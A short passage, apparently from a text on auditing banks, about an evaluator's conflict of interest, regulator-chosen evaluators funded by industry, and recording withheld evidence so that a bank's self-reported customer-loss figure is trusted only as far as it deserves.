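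The evaluator may also have a conflict of interest if she depends on the bank for her next contract. A regulator could reduce this conflict by choosing the evaluator and charging the industry for the work. If a bank refuses to show her its commission contracts or search logs, she should list what was missing next to the result. The bank could still publish a low figure for customer loss, but that figure would deserve little more trust than a Level 1 profile.
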